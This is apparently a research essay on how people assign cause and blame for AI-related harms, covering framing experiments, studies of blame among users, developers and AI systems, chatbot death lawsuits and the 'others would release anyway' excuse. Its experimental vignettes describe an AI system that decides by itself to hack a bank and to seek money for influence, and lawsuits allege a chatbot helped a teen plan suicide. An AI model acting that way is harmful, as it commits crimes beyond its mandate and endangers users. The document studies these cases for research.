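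According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, and people who have since used much more capable AI might find early dates easier to believe. The survey varied the forecast date, but calling an outcome the default may affect whether readers think it will happen at all.

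Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, came closer to testing an inevitability framing. In late 2024, they showed people in the United States, Germany and Italy a speech by an invented politician. The optimistic version said automation and AI "will lead to a better future", the pessimistic version said they "will lead to a worse future", and the balanced version said their impact is uncertain. A control group read no speech.

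The 11,418 participants then said whether politicians should intervene, and 64% of the control group said yes. The pessimistic speech raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced speech by 4.0. The optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6 points, though this effect was not significant in a simpler test. The optimistic speech also reduced willingness to sign a petition about AI by 3.0 points, and the balanced speech reduced it by 3.5. The pessimistic speech had no significant effect on willingness to sign.

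The pessimistic speech didn't discourage participants, though it should have if certainty about a bad future makes people give up. But it was both gloomier and more certain than the balanced speech, so the experiment can't separate the effects of gloom and certainty. The politician also promises to protect workers, which implies that action could help. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy views.

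*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared how compelling 1,063 Americans found messages on six themes. Participants saw four messages at a time, drawn from a set of 18, and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Some theme has to come last in a ranking like this, even if every message makes people more willing to act. The study also did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, so its results don't show that warnings about extinction backfire.

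### The same facts in different words

The closest existing experiment to a test of the "default" label instead tested whether people think differently about AI after reading descriptions that make it sound human. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave US participants seven or eight pages about language models or about recommendation systems, such as those YouTube uses. The pages came in two versions with the same underlying content but different wording. For example, participants assigned to language models read either that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

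Before and after reading, participants answered questions on subjects such as losing control of AI and whether it will replace doctors. They also ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms. Hou and colleagues compared 366 people who had read the human-like wording with 352 who had not. The evidence favoured little or no difference on 12 of 13 measures, including all three responsibility rankings, and was inconclusive on the other.

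Another 97 people read articles about AI's dangers. Their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative, so opinions can change in one sitting. Their confidence in safety testing also fell, but Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after, which may explain part of the drop. Even these articles hardly changed how they ranked the responsibility of users and developers.

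These results make it less likely that one word has a large effect. Still, "default" might have a larger effect than human-like wording, because it suggests what will happen. Wording can have some effect. When researchers in Germany gave 862 people a news-style article about AI, machine-like wording increased trust in AI.

No published experiment seems to have tested the effect of describing AI, or an AI catastrophe, as inevitable or as the default while holding the facts fixed, although "default" is such a common word that a search could easily miss an experiment that used it. The closest experiment is about climate change. *Wired to fail?*, a conference abstract, describes an experiment planned for spring 2026 in which some participants read that evolution left people ill-equipped to deal with distant threats, to test whether this makes them more fatalistic and less supportive of climate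 policies. The abstract gives no results.

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for researchers and advocates, recommends moving away from narratives about "inevitable harms". That may be good advice, but the guide's survey experiments did not test it. According to the methods supplement, the surveys had 7,867 participants, and all the messages were about understanding AI and its biases.

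### Alarm or resignation

One prediction is that calling catastrophe the default will make people think it is likely, worry more, and support action to prevent it. The experiments with bad news provide some evidence for this, since the article on risks and the news about electricity use both increased support for regulation.

The opposite prediction is that the label will make action seem useless. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) describes US Senate hearings at which people from the industry often suggested that AI was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." The paper attributes his view to a belief that technology is inevitable, but he may have been making a political forecast. Someone can doubt that a pause will happen and still think it would work.

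Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026), in *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, use the term "AI resignation" for young people's experience of AI as an overpowering and seemingly inevitable force, which can make them feel less able to act. There is also some experimental evidence that gloomy messages discourage people. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy*, ran experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Participants who read that AI replaces jobs were less willing to engage politically with AI's future than those who read that it creates jobs.

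In AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo suggests telling people that AI's future is "not predetermined". The idea is sensible, but the experiments compared two effects on jobs that could be equally avoidable or unavoidable, so they did not test it.

"Inevitable" and "default" may also have different effects. Calling a catastrophe inevitable means that nothing will prevent it, while calling it the default, in the conditional sense, means that countermeasures might. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that narratives in which AI's path is predetermined narrow the range of policies people consider. One of their examples is MIRI's *The Problem*, which is an odd choice because MIRI calls extinction the default outcome only if governments fail to halt development, and it wants them to halt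 it. But if scholars can read a conditional warning as a claim that the outcome is predetermined, other readers probably can too.

Both predictions could be right about different people. If the label alarmed half of its readers and discouraged the other half, average support for action might not change. Researchers should therefore ask participants whether they think action would work, as well as whether they support it.

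### A test of the word "default"

In a simple version of the missing experiment, everybody would read that a company has built a powerful AI system and has two options. One group's text would continue:

"The default option is to release the system now, which brings an 80% chance that someone will use it to cause a catastrophe. The other option is to finish the safety work first, which cuts the chance to 10%."

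The other group would read the same text with "The first option" in place of "The default option". Participants would then rate, from 0 to 100:

- how likely a catastrophe is
- how far the release and the misuse would each have caused it, if the company released the system now and a catastrophe followed
- how much blame the company would deserve in that case
- how strongly they support a law that requires the safety work
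- how much difference such a law would make

The story has a conjunctive structure, since the catastrophe needs both the release and the misuse. If "default" makes the release seem more normal, people should rate it as less of a cause. The experiments with colliding balls suggest that norms can affect such judgments before an outcome is known. The possible effects of the label lead to different predictions:

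| Effect of the label | Likelihood of catastrophe | Release as a cause | Blame for the company | Support for the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms people | Higher | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Higher |
| Makes action seem useless | Same or higher | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Lower |
| Makes the release seem normal | No clear prediction | Lower | Probably lower | No clear prediction |

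The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect, *d*, measured in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

*n* = 15.7 / *d*².

That gives about 175 people per group for an effect of 0.3 and about 393 for an effect of 0.2. Brodeur and colleagues got 394 for 0.2 by using a *t*-test, which is slightly more exact. Planning for the smaller effect is safer, since human-like wording made so little difference.

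Researchers should also choose their main question in advance. If they tested likelihood, the release's causal rating, blame and support separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive could be nearly one in five. They could make the causal rating the main result, or test all four at the stricter 1.25% level, which would require about 558 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2.

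A non-significant difference would not rule out an effect of the label, because the sample might have been too small to detect it. But suppose the two groups, with 393 people each, gave the release the same average causal rating. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.14 to 0.14 standard deviations, which excludes an effect of 0.2 in either direction. That would be evidence against the idea that the word changes causal judgments, at least after one reading. A clear rise in the release's causal rating would be even stronger evidence against the theory, which predicts a fall. Increased support for the law would count against resignation as the main reaction, and no change in perceived likelihood would count against alarm.

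The main confound is that readers may take "default" as information about likelihood. The text gives the chance of catastrophe under each option but not how likely the company is to choose each one. Someone who reads that early release is the default might sensibly infer that the company will probably choose it, and therefore forecast a risk closer to 80% than to 10%. That inference would be much like inferring what is normal from someone's explanation, and it wouldn't show that the label had misled anyone.

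One solution is to add two more groups, who read the same two versions plus a sentence saying that the company is equally likely to choose either option, which lets them work out that the overall chance of catastrophe is 45%. If the label raises the perceived likelihood only when this sentence is missing, readers are probably treating the label as information about what the company will choose. An effect that remains when the sentence is included would be harder to justify. Comparing the label's effect with and without the sentence takes more people, about 785 in each of the four groups to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two effects.

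The extra sentence would also help explain any change in the causal ratings. Without it, people might rate the release as less of a cause because they think the company is likely to choose it, or because they think the choice is acceptable. Since the sentence fixes the odds at even, a lower causal rating would suggest that people took "default" to mean that the company was allowed to release the system.

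## Dividing blame for an AI harm among user, developer and system

In the experiments with pens, dice and motion detectors, two people or events combined to cause an outcome. The release case also includes a model that wrote the hacking program, so an observer might blame the model as well as the developer or the user. Two sets of experiments from 2026 tested how people divide responsibility in such cases, and lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots have raised the question in court.

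### A request for money and a bank hack

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used a story in which Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". He says nothing about breaking the law. The system works out for itself that the best way is to hack into accounts at Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

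In the first of five studies, 50 people from the UK and the US rated Henry and the system from 0 to 100 on how much each caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution. The system averaged 80.4 for causing the losses and 78.4 for blame, while Henry averaged 42.2 and 45.0.

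Research on norms would predict this, because Henry made an ordinary request and the system committed a crime. But the study can't show that norm-breaking made the difference, because the system also hacked the bank intentionally and acted last, just before the losses. Carro and Lagnado point out that earlier research linked all three features to higher causal ratings. When participants explained their answers, 26% of the responses mentioned intention or foreseeability, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned a broken norm. These explanations don't settle the question either, because people don't always know what influenced their judgments.

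The other four studies, each with about 160 people, changed who set the goal, who chose the means and who else was involved. The average causal ratings from all five were:

| Study | What happened | Henry | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Henry asked for money, AI chose to hack | 42.2 | 80.4 | |
| 2 | Henry ordered the hack | 82.0 | 62.2 | |
| 2 | Henry asked for money, AI chose to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 | |
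| 2 | AI chose both the goal and the hack | 48.0 | 78.1 | |
| 3 | AI ordered the hack, Henry did it | 84.4 | 56.3 | |
| 3 | AI asked for money, Henry chose to hack | 92.7 | 27.4 | |
| 4 | Henry ordered the hack, developer ignored a warning | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| 4 | AI chose to hack, developer tested too little | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| 5 | Henry ordered the hack, AI split in two | 88.7 | 51.8 and 56.7 | |
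| 5 | AI chose to hack, AI split in two | 25.0 | 68.7 and 78.4 | |

In the second study, Henry got a higher rating than the system when he ordered the hack, even though the system carried it out and acted last. Being closest to the harm is therefore not enough to make something the main cause. Carro and Lagnado think participants gave the larger role to whoever acted freely and deliberately, and saw a system that followed orders as having little choice. Hart and Honoré had earlier given free and deliberate action the same importance.

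The second study doesn't isolate normality either. Henry's intention and his rule-breaking changed together, and he was now "a malicious user" in the story. A cleaner test would keep the system's actions and aims the same and change only whether its instructions allowed it to access bank accounts.

In one version, the AI chose both the goal and the means. Henry only told the system about his plans for a political campaign, and it decided on its own that money would increase its influence. Participants still gave him 48.0 for causing the losses and 49.4 for blame, about the same as when he had asked for money. This is the oddest result because it is hard to see what he did wrong. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people may assume humans keep ultimate control over AI, though they did not measure this.

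### When a person and an AI system swap roles

The third study reversed the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and Henry did the hacking. When the AI asked only for money and Henry chose to hack the bank, his causal rating was 92.7, compared with 79.5 for the AI when it had made the same choice. For giving the vague instruction, Henry's rating was 50.9 and the AI's was 27.4. Henry also got the higher rating in both roles when the instruction was to hack the bank.

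Participants therefore held a person more responsible than an AI for the same conduct. In the original story, the AI got the higher rating, but it had also done something worse than Henry did. A single story in which people blame the AI more than the user can't show that people judge machines more harshly than they judge humans.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that studies of automated vehicles have produced mixed results. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues found that people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when the two shared a car and both made mistakes. In 2021 Matija Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. The two teams made different comparisons, so their findings may not conflict.

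Awad's human drivers resemble what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure he or she had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Henry largely escaped blame when he made an innocent request, perhaps because readers of the story knew that the system had chosen the crime by itself. Real investigators may not know that at first, and the nearest person is then much easier to blame.

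### Adding a careless developer

The fourth study added the company that developed the system. When Henry ordered the hack, the company's tests had shown that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat competitors. When the AI chose to hack, the company had not done enough security testing. The company's causal ratings were high in both versions, at 77.9 and 81.8, so it seems to have mattered little whether the company ignored a known risk or tested too little.

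The first version resembles the release case. If the result carries over, people who think the developer broke a norm will rate the user slightly above the developer and the model well below both, though the gap between Henry and the company narrowly missed statistical significance. The formula for causal strength also gave the user a higher score than the developer, 0.92 versus 0.82, for an observer who saw early release as a violation.

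When Henry had made an innocent request, adding the company lowered his rating from 50.9 to 38.1. The AI's rating changed less, from 79.5 to 73.3. Carro and Lagnado conclude that a new human actor changes how people judge other humans but not how they judge the AI.

Participants' estimates of what would have happened otherwise suggest a more specific reason. When the story mentioned the company, they put the likelihood of the losses without Henry at 57 out of 100 on average, compared with 41 when it did not. Their average estimate without the AI was 19 in both versions. If millions of people use a badly tested system, somebody else's request could have set it off, so Henry seems more replaceable than the system.

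But this explanation can't be complete. When Henry ordered the hack, adding the company also made him seem more replaceable (from 24 to 59), but his causal rating rose slightly, from 82.0 to 85.7. Perhaps people who order a crime get a high rating whether or not someone else would have done the same.

People tend to rate one necessary factor lower when another is abnormal. This tendency, called supersession, may also have lowered Henry's rating, but it would not explain why the AI's rating did not fall as much. If we extend Icard and colleagues' formula to three necessary factors, each factor's score is 1 minus its own normality, plus the product of all three normalities. The company's carelessness changes only the product in Henry's and the AI's scores, so it should lower both by the same amount.

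The comparison also has a weakness, since the two studies had different participants and their stories differed in other ways. In the story with the company, Henry left the system unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. That should have made him look worse, so it probably isn't why his rating fell.

In the fifth study, Henry's rating fell even further, even though the story added no new person. Carro and Lagnado split the system into a language model that planned the hack and a software tool that carried it out. When the AI chose to hack, Henry's rating was 25.0, half of what it had been when the story described a single system. This counts against the idea that a human's rating falls only when another human is added. Participants may have divided responsibility among more parties, although they rated each party on a separate scale and the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

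Incident reports could have the same effect. A report that lists the language model, the agent software and the safety filter separately might make the user seem less of a cause than one that lists "the AI system", even if both describe the same incident. Splitting the system made little difference when Henry had ordered the hack, so this effect is probably greatest when the user meant no harm.

### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

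Carro and Lagnado's participants could blame the AI without deciding who should pay. A court has to decide who pays, and it can't choose the AI, which is not a legal person and can't owe damages. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested how people reassign the AI's share of the fault when they have to give it to somebody else.

In one study, 199 people in the United States acted as mock jurors. They first learned three tests for legal fault: whether a party took reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened without that party's conduct, and whether the party could have foreseen it. Each person then judged two of four accidents, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. For each accident, they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer (the company that offers the system).

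Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks on both accidents, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some of the fault for at least one of them. They blamed it more often for the leaked manuscript and the lost data, where the deployer had also contributed to the harm, than for the kidnapping and the weight-loss plan. Thinking of everyday AI systems as having humanlike minds was at most weakly related to blaming the AI.

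Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that the AI could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three people who had judged the leaked manuscript started with the same four percentages and ended up with different ones:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, first person | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
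| Second answer, second person | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Second answer, third person | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

The first person gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second divided it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third increased the victim's and the user's shares and reduced the deployer's. Under a rule that reduces a victim's compensation by the victim's percentage of fault, the third person's change would reduce the manuscript author's compensation for a $100,000 loss by $15,000.

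Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" when it reaches the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They measured leakage in two ways, ignoring very small changes. By the first measure, which assumes the deployer should inherit all the AI's blame, the second and third people both leaked blame, as did 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). If scaling up everyone else's share is acceptable, only the third person leaked blame, along with 26 of 95 answers (27%). The second count leaves out two answers that had given the AI all the blame, because there were no other shares to scale up.

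The range from 27% to 73% therefore comes from the choice of baseline, not from uncertainty about what participants did. The first baseline treats the AI like an employee, whose employer is liable for the employee's whole share. The second treats it like a bankrupt defendant, whose share American courts commonly divide among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. A writer who quotes 73% assumes that the deployer should answer for everything the AI does, which is a reasonable position but not one the experiment can support.

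The experiment also had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without hearing about the AI's legal status, so even the 27% may include changes that people would have made anyway.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend letting a victim collect full compensation from either the deployer or the user when both have been careless with generative AI. This would help when blame shifts to a user who has no money, but not when it shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers on the first measure.

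### The chatbot death cases

In court, each side can try to present the other's conduct as the violation. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, calling his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" in a complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They alleged that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide and that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide.

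The family's lawyers also say that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). They also claim that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). "Expect" is again ambiguous, because customers might predict that a chatbot will sometimes give dangerous answers and still feel entitled to a safer one.

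In November 2025, OpenAI responded that the chat history showed ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death, that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for several years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI also said Raine had told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people he trusted and that they ignored him (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025).

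In the same answer, OpenAI argues that Adam Raine broke its terms of service by using ChatGPT while underage. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also cites a term that prohibits users from asking for advice about suicide. Futurism quotes a passage from the answer that attributes the harm, if anything caused it, to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

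These terms are a prescriptive norm, but OpenAI wrote them, so a judge or juror could reasonably give them less weight than a law and ask whether the company enforced them. It also matters whether following them would have prevented the death. OpenAI's argument that he was already at risk suggests it might not have, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that his misuse caused the death. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, though, because lawyers often plead alternative defences.

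Plaintiffs in some of the other cases against OpenAI rely on a stronger source, a statute that makes it a crime to aid a suicide. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that four of these cases, not including *Raine*, use negligence per se, a theory that treats breaking a statute as proof of carelessness.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* began earlier, in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. According to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026), she said that the service had few, if any, ways to protect her son or alert an adult, and that its chatbot misleadingly presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and even a psychotherapist. Her complaint concerned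 missing safeguards as well as what the chatbot wrote. Whether a missing safeguard counts as a cause may depend on whether the company was supposed to provide it, as with the neighbour who did not water the flowers.

No jury decided that question. In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the federal court in Florida dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, so the settlement isn't evidence that Garcia's account was right.

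In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and put them on hold until they had a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* among them. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on December 1, 2026, that families were pursuing their claims in San Francisco.

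Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, but also of releasing successive models with too little safety testing. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June. Nine state courts may therefore consider many of the same claims, and they could reach different conclusions about what the company was supposed to do.

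### Foreseeability and superseding cause

Courts have their own tests for whether an event was abnormal. To judge foreseeability, they consider whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated this kind of harm. A court may also decide that an extraordinary event between the defendant's conduct and the harm was a superseding cause. This relieves the defendant of liability, even though the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. In *Carter v. Towne*, the carelessness of the mother and aunt relieved the gunpowder seller of liability in this way.

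A superseding cause resembles the supersession that psychologists have measured, but it usually decides whether a defendant is liable at all, while a causal rating can fall by just a few points. The law also depends more on what people could have predicted. An observer may call a user who asks for a hacking program the cause simply because the user is breaking the law, even though the request may not surprise anybody. Courts are generally reluctant to let a crime excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless precisely because it made such a crime more likely. In the release case, the unfinished test was meant to find out whether hostile users could get past the model's safeguards, so the developer would find it hard to argue that a hostile user was unforeseeable.

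The answer also depends on how broadly someone describes the harm. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A developer can much more easily foresee that some users will discuss violent plans with a chatbot than that a particular man will attack a particular university.

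Carro and Lagnado's results have the same ambiguity. When Henry ordered the hack, participants rated the losses as more foreseeable for the developer (80.8) than for Henry (71.3). They may have meant that the developer should have expected some attack on a bank, rather than this particular one. An investigator should therefore write down how specifically the harm is described before asking whether it was foreseeable.

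People can also change their view of foreseeability when they learn what depends on it. In the last part of Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, some participants learned that a victim with any fault at all would receive nothing. One then cut the manuscript author's fault from 20% to zero, explaining that the author could not have foreseen what the editor would do. Participants rarely crossed the threshold that mattered, doing so in 10 of 258 answers across four such rules, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned about other rules. But those who crossed it and explained why usually gave a new reason about the facts and didn't mention the money.

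### Swapping the norms in the release case

The earlier check for investigators was to change a single rule and see whether their judgments changed. When several parties contributed to a harm, investigators can also suppose that a different party broke the rule and see how much each party's blame rating changes. This procedure is inferred from the experiments, and nobody seems to have tested it.

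The investigator starts by listing the contributors without deciding who did wrong. In the release case, they are the developer, the user and the model. If the clinic had also left a known flaw in its records software, and the hacking program had exploited it, the clinic would be listed too. The investigator should decide at this stage whether to list the model as one item or several, since splitting it could lower the user's rating. If someone must pay for the harm, the investigator should also state who takes on any fault that reviewers assign to the model.

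The next step is to draw the structure. As before, *R*, *A* and *H* stand for the early release, the user's request and the harm. Let *M* be 1 if the model writes the program, *U* be 1 if the user runs it and publishes the records, and *K* be 1 if the clinic has left the flaw in place. Then

*M* = min(*R*, *A*) and *H* = min(*M*, *U*, *K*).

The harm needed every one of these, so breaking a rule should raise a party's causal rating.

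The investigator then lists the norms in force and where each one comes from. In this invented version, the entries might be:

| Conduct | What usually happens | What the rules require | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer releases early | Most developers finish testing | Finish the test before launch | Company policy |
| User requests and runs the program | Hostile requests are common | Do not break into computers | Criminal law |
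| Model writes the program | Models usually refuse | Refuse such requests | Developer's specification |
| Clinic leaves the flaw | Many clinics are slow to fix flaws | No deadline for fixing flaws | None |

For the swapped version, the investigator changes two rules and nothing else. Company policy now lets staff finish testing after launch, and a law sets a deadline for fixing known flaws, which the clinic has missed. The conduct of all four parties and the usual practice stay the same. One group of reviewers reads the original version and another reads the swapped one, so nobody has to look consistent. Everyone rates each party's causal role and blame separately, from 0 to 100. With ten reviewers in each group, the average causal ratings might come out like this (the figures are made up):

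| Party | Developer broke a rule | Clinic broke a rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 80 | 55 | −25 |
| User | 90 | 88 | −2 |
| Model | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Clinic | 20 | 60 | +40 |

Small groups give noisy results. In Carro and Lagnado's studies, individual ratings often had a standard deviation of around 30 points. With that spread and ten reviewers per version, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 26 points (1.96 × 30 × √(2/10)). The clinic's change is larger than that, but the developer's is not. With 40 reviewers per version, this margin would fall to about 13 points, and a 25-point change would be reasonably clear.

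The investigator should report the ratings under the rules that actually applied, and how much they changed in the swapped version. Here the investigator could write that the harm required the early release, the user's actions and the clinic's flaw. The clinic's causal rating could be described as depending heavily on whether a law had set a deadline, and the user's as hardly changing, with a note that ten reviewers were too few to be sure about the developer's. If the parties disagree about which rules applied, as OpenAI and the Raine family do, the investigator can report the ratings under each side's rules and let the court choose between them.

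## Judging the excuse that someone else would have done it

After the leak, the developer might say that early release is normal because every lab releases models before testing ends. Counting releases or checking the rules can test that claim. The developer might also say that its release made no difference, because a rival was about to release a similar model and the records would have leaked anyway. This claim is easy to confuse with the first, but it depends on what that one rival would have done.

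Whether early release is normal and whether someone else would have done it are separate questions. Every lab may release early, but if only this developer's model could write the hacking program, no rival would have taken its place. Even if early release is rare and widely condemned, a single reckless rival with a finished model could make it true that someone else would have done it.

### Two releases, or one release and a rival in waiting

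In the version where either of two untested models was enough for the leak, *H* = max(*R*, *S*) for the two releases, and Icard and colleagues' measure gives each release a score equal to its own normality. Suppose that observers accept the first release as standard practice (normality 0.9) but regard the second as a violation (0.2), perhaps because the second developer had promised a regulator that it would finish its tests. The measure predicts that people will call the first developer more of a cause, even though the second broke its promise.

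This reverses the result for the original case, where the leak needed both a release and an abnormal request:

| How observers see the release | Normality | Score when the leak also needed an abnormal request | Score when either of two releases was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard practice | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.9 |
| A violation | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

Hearing that "everyone does this" should make people see a developer as less of a cause of an outcome if its release was necessary for that outcome, and as more of a cause if the outcome would have happened anyway. It may still lead them to blame the developer less in both cases.

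Now suppose that the second developer released nothing. It had a similar untested model ready, and would have released it only if the first developer had held back. The equation for the leak is the same, but *S* now depends on *R*:

*S* = 1 − *R*.

To test whether the first release was necessary for the leak, we imagine that it didn't happen and decide whether the rival can react. If the rival can react, it releases its own model and the leak still happens. The first release was then unnecessary, so its score equals its normality, as before. If we instead assume the rival does only what it actually did, the user has no model to ask and nothing leaks. The first release was then necessary as well as sufficient, so it scores 1 however normal it was.

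The measure leaves open which of these to choose, but Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual causation settles it. The definition lets us suppose that the rival stays out, because that is what happened, and under that supposition the leak depends on the release. The first developer therefore caused the leak, and the rival, like the backup assassin, did not.

The developer can accept all this and still say that holding back would have achieved nothing. A normality score can't refute that, because it measures how readily people imagine the release and doesn't measure how likely the rival was to step in.

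### How much difference holding back would have made

We can check the second claim by estimating the chance of harm with and without the release, and subtracting. Suppose (the figures are again made up) that the developer's model has a 10% chance of causing a serious leak, and that a rival has an equally risky one. The rival is 80% likely to release its model if the developer holds back, and won't release it if the developer goes ahead. Holding back then lowers the chance of a leak from 10% to 8%, which is a fifth of the reduction it would achieve with no rival.

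The result is very different if the rival is 80% likely to release regardless of what the developer does. If the two models cause leaks independently, the chance of at least one leak is 17.2% when the developer releases and 8% when it doesn't. Holding back now lowers the risk by 9.2 percentage points, because the developer's release would add to the rival's risk rather than replace it. Someone who says "other labs are releasing anyway" is describing this second situation, where the excuse is much weaker.

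The main exception is a harm that is mostly done the first time it happens. If a rival's model has already published working instructions for a weapon, a second copy adds little further harm.

Timing matters too, because if the rival would have released six months later, the clinic would have had six more months to repair its software. Anyone checking the excuse should therefore ask for evidence that the rival had a finished model and a planned release date, and ask what safeguards that model had. The developer's own belief that a rival was about to release is weak evidence, because that belief excuses the developer.

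When people judge responsibility, they seem to consider how replaceable someone was. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, propose that people imagine somebody else in the person's place and ask whether the outcome would have changed. Their model predicts that people hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. This fits the bank-hack stories, where Henry's rating for an innocent request fell once participants thought the losses would probably have happened without him.

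### What the excuse does to the people who use it

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) tested whether people behave worse when they can tell themselves that somebody else will do the harm anyway. They offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy mouse. Everyone first watched a video of mice dying in gas.

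Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight without learning what anyone else chose. Each group had eight mice, and all eight died if even one member took the money. In the groups, 58.6% of people took it, including at least one in every group, so all the groups' mice died.

The reasoning behind this is simple enough to write down. Let *c* be how much someone minds the deaths of the eight mice, measured in units of what €10 is worth to them, and let *p* be the chance that all seven others refuse the money. Refusing saves the mice only with probability *p*, so a person who cares only about consequences will take the money if

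*p* × *c* ≤ 1.

Someone deciding alone about the same mice has *p* = 1 and refuses whenever *c* is above 1, while someone who puts *p* at 10% refuses only if *c* is above 10.

About half of the group members put *p*, the chance that the other seven would all refuse the money, at 10% or less. The true figure was about 0.2% (0.414 to the seventh power), because 58.6% of people took the money. The excuse was therefore even more likely to be true than most of them realised. But each person who used it also helped to make it true for the other seven. Falk and colleagues estimate from the answers that only 8.9% would have killed eight mice if the decision had been theirs alone, and that 13.6% would have refused the money whatever they expected the others to do.

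The difference between 46.0% and 58.6% is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where participants could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. People in groups became more selfish when they made the choice a second time, while those who decided alone did not change on average. In another version, group members chose one after another, and almost nobody gave to the charity once they learned that somebody had already taken the money. AI companies are in a similar position, since they can see what their rivals have released.

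A 2013 experiment by Falk and Szech seemed to show that markets erode moral values, but Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir found that repeated play, rather than market interaction, had produced the effect. That objection doesn't apply to the group experiment with mice because each participant chose only once.

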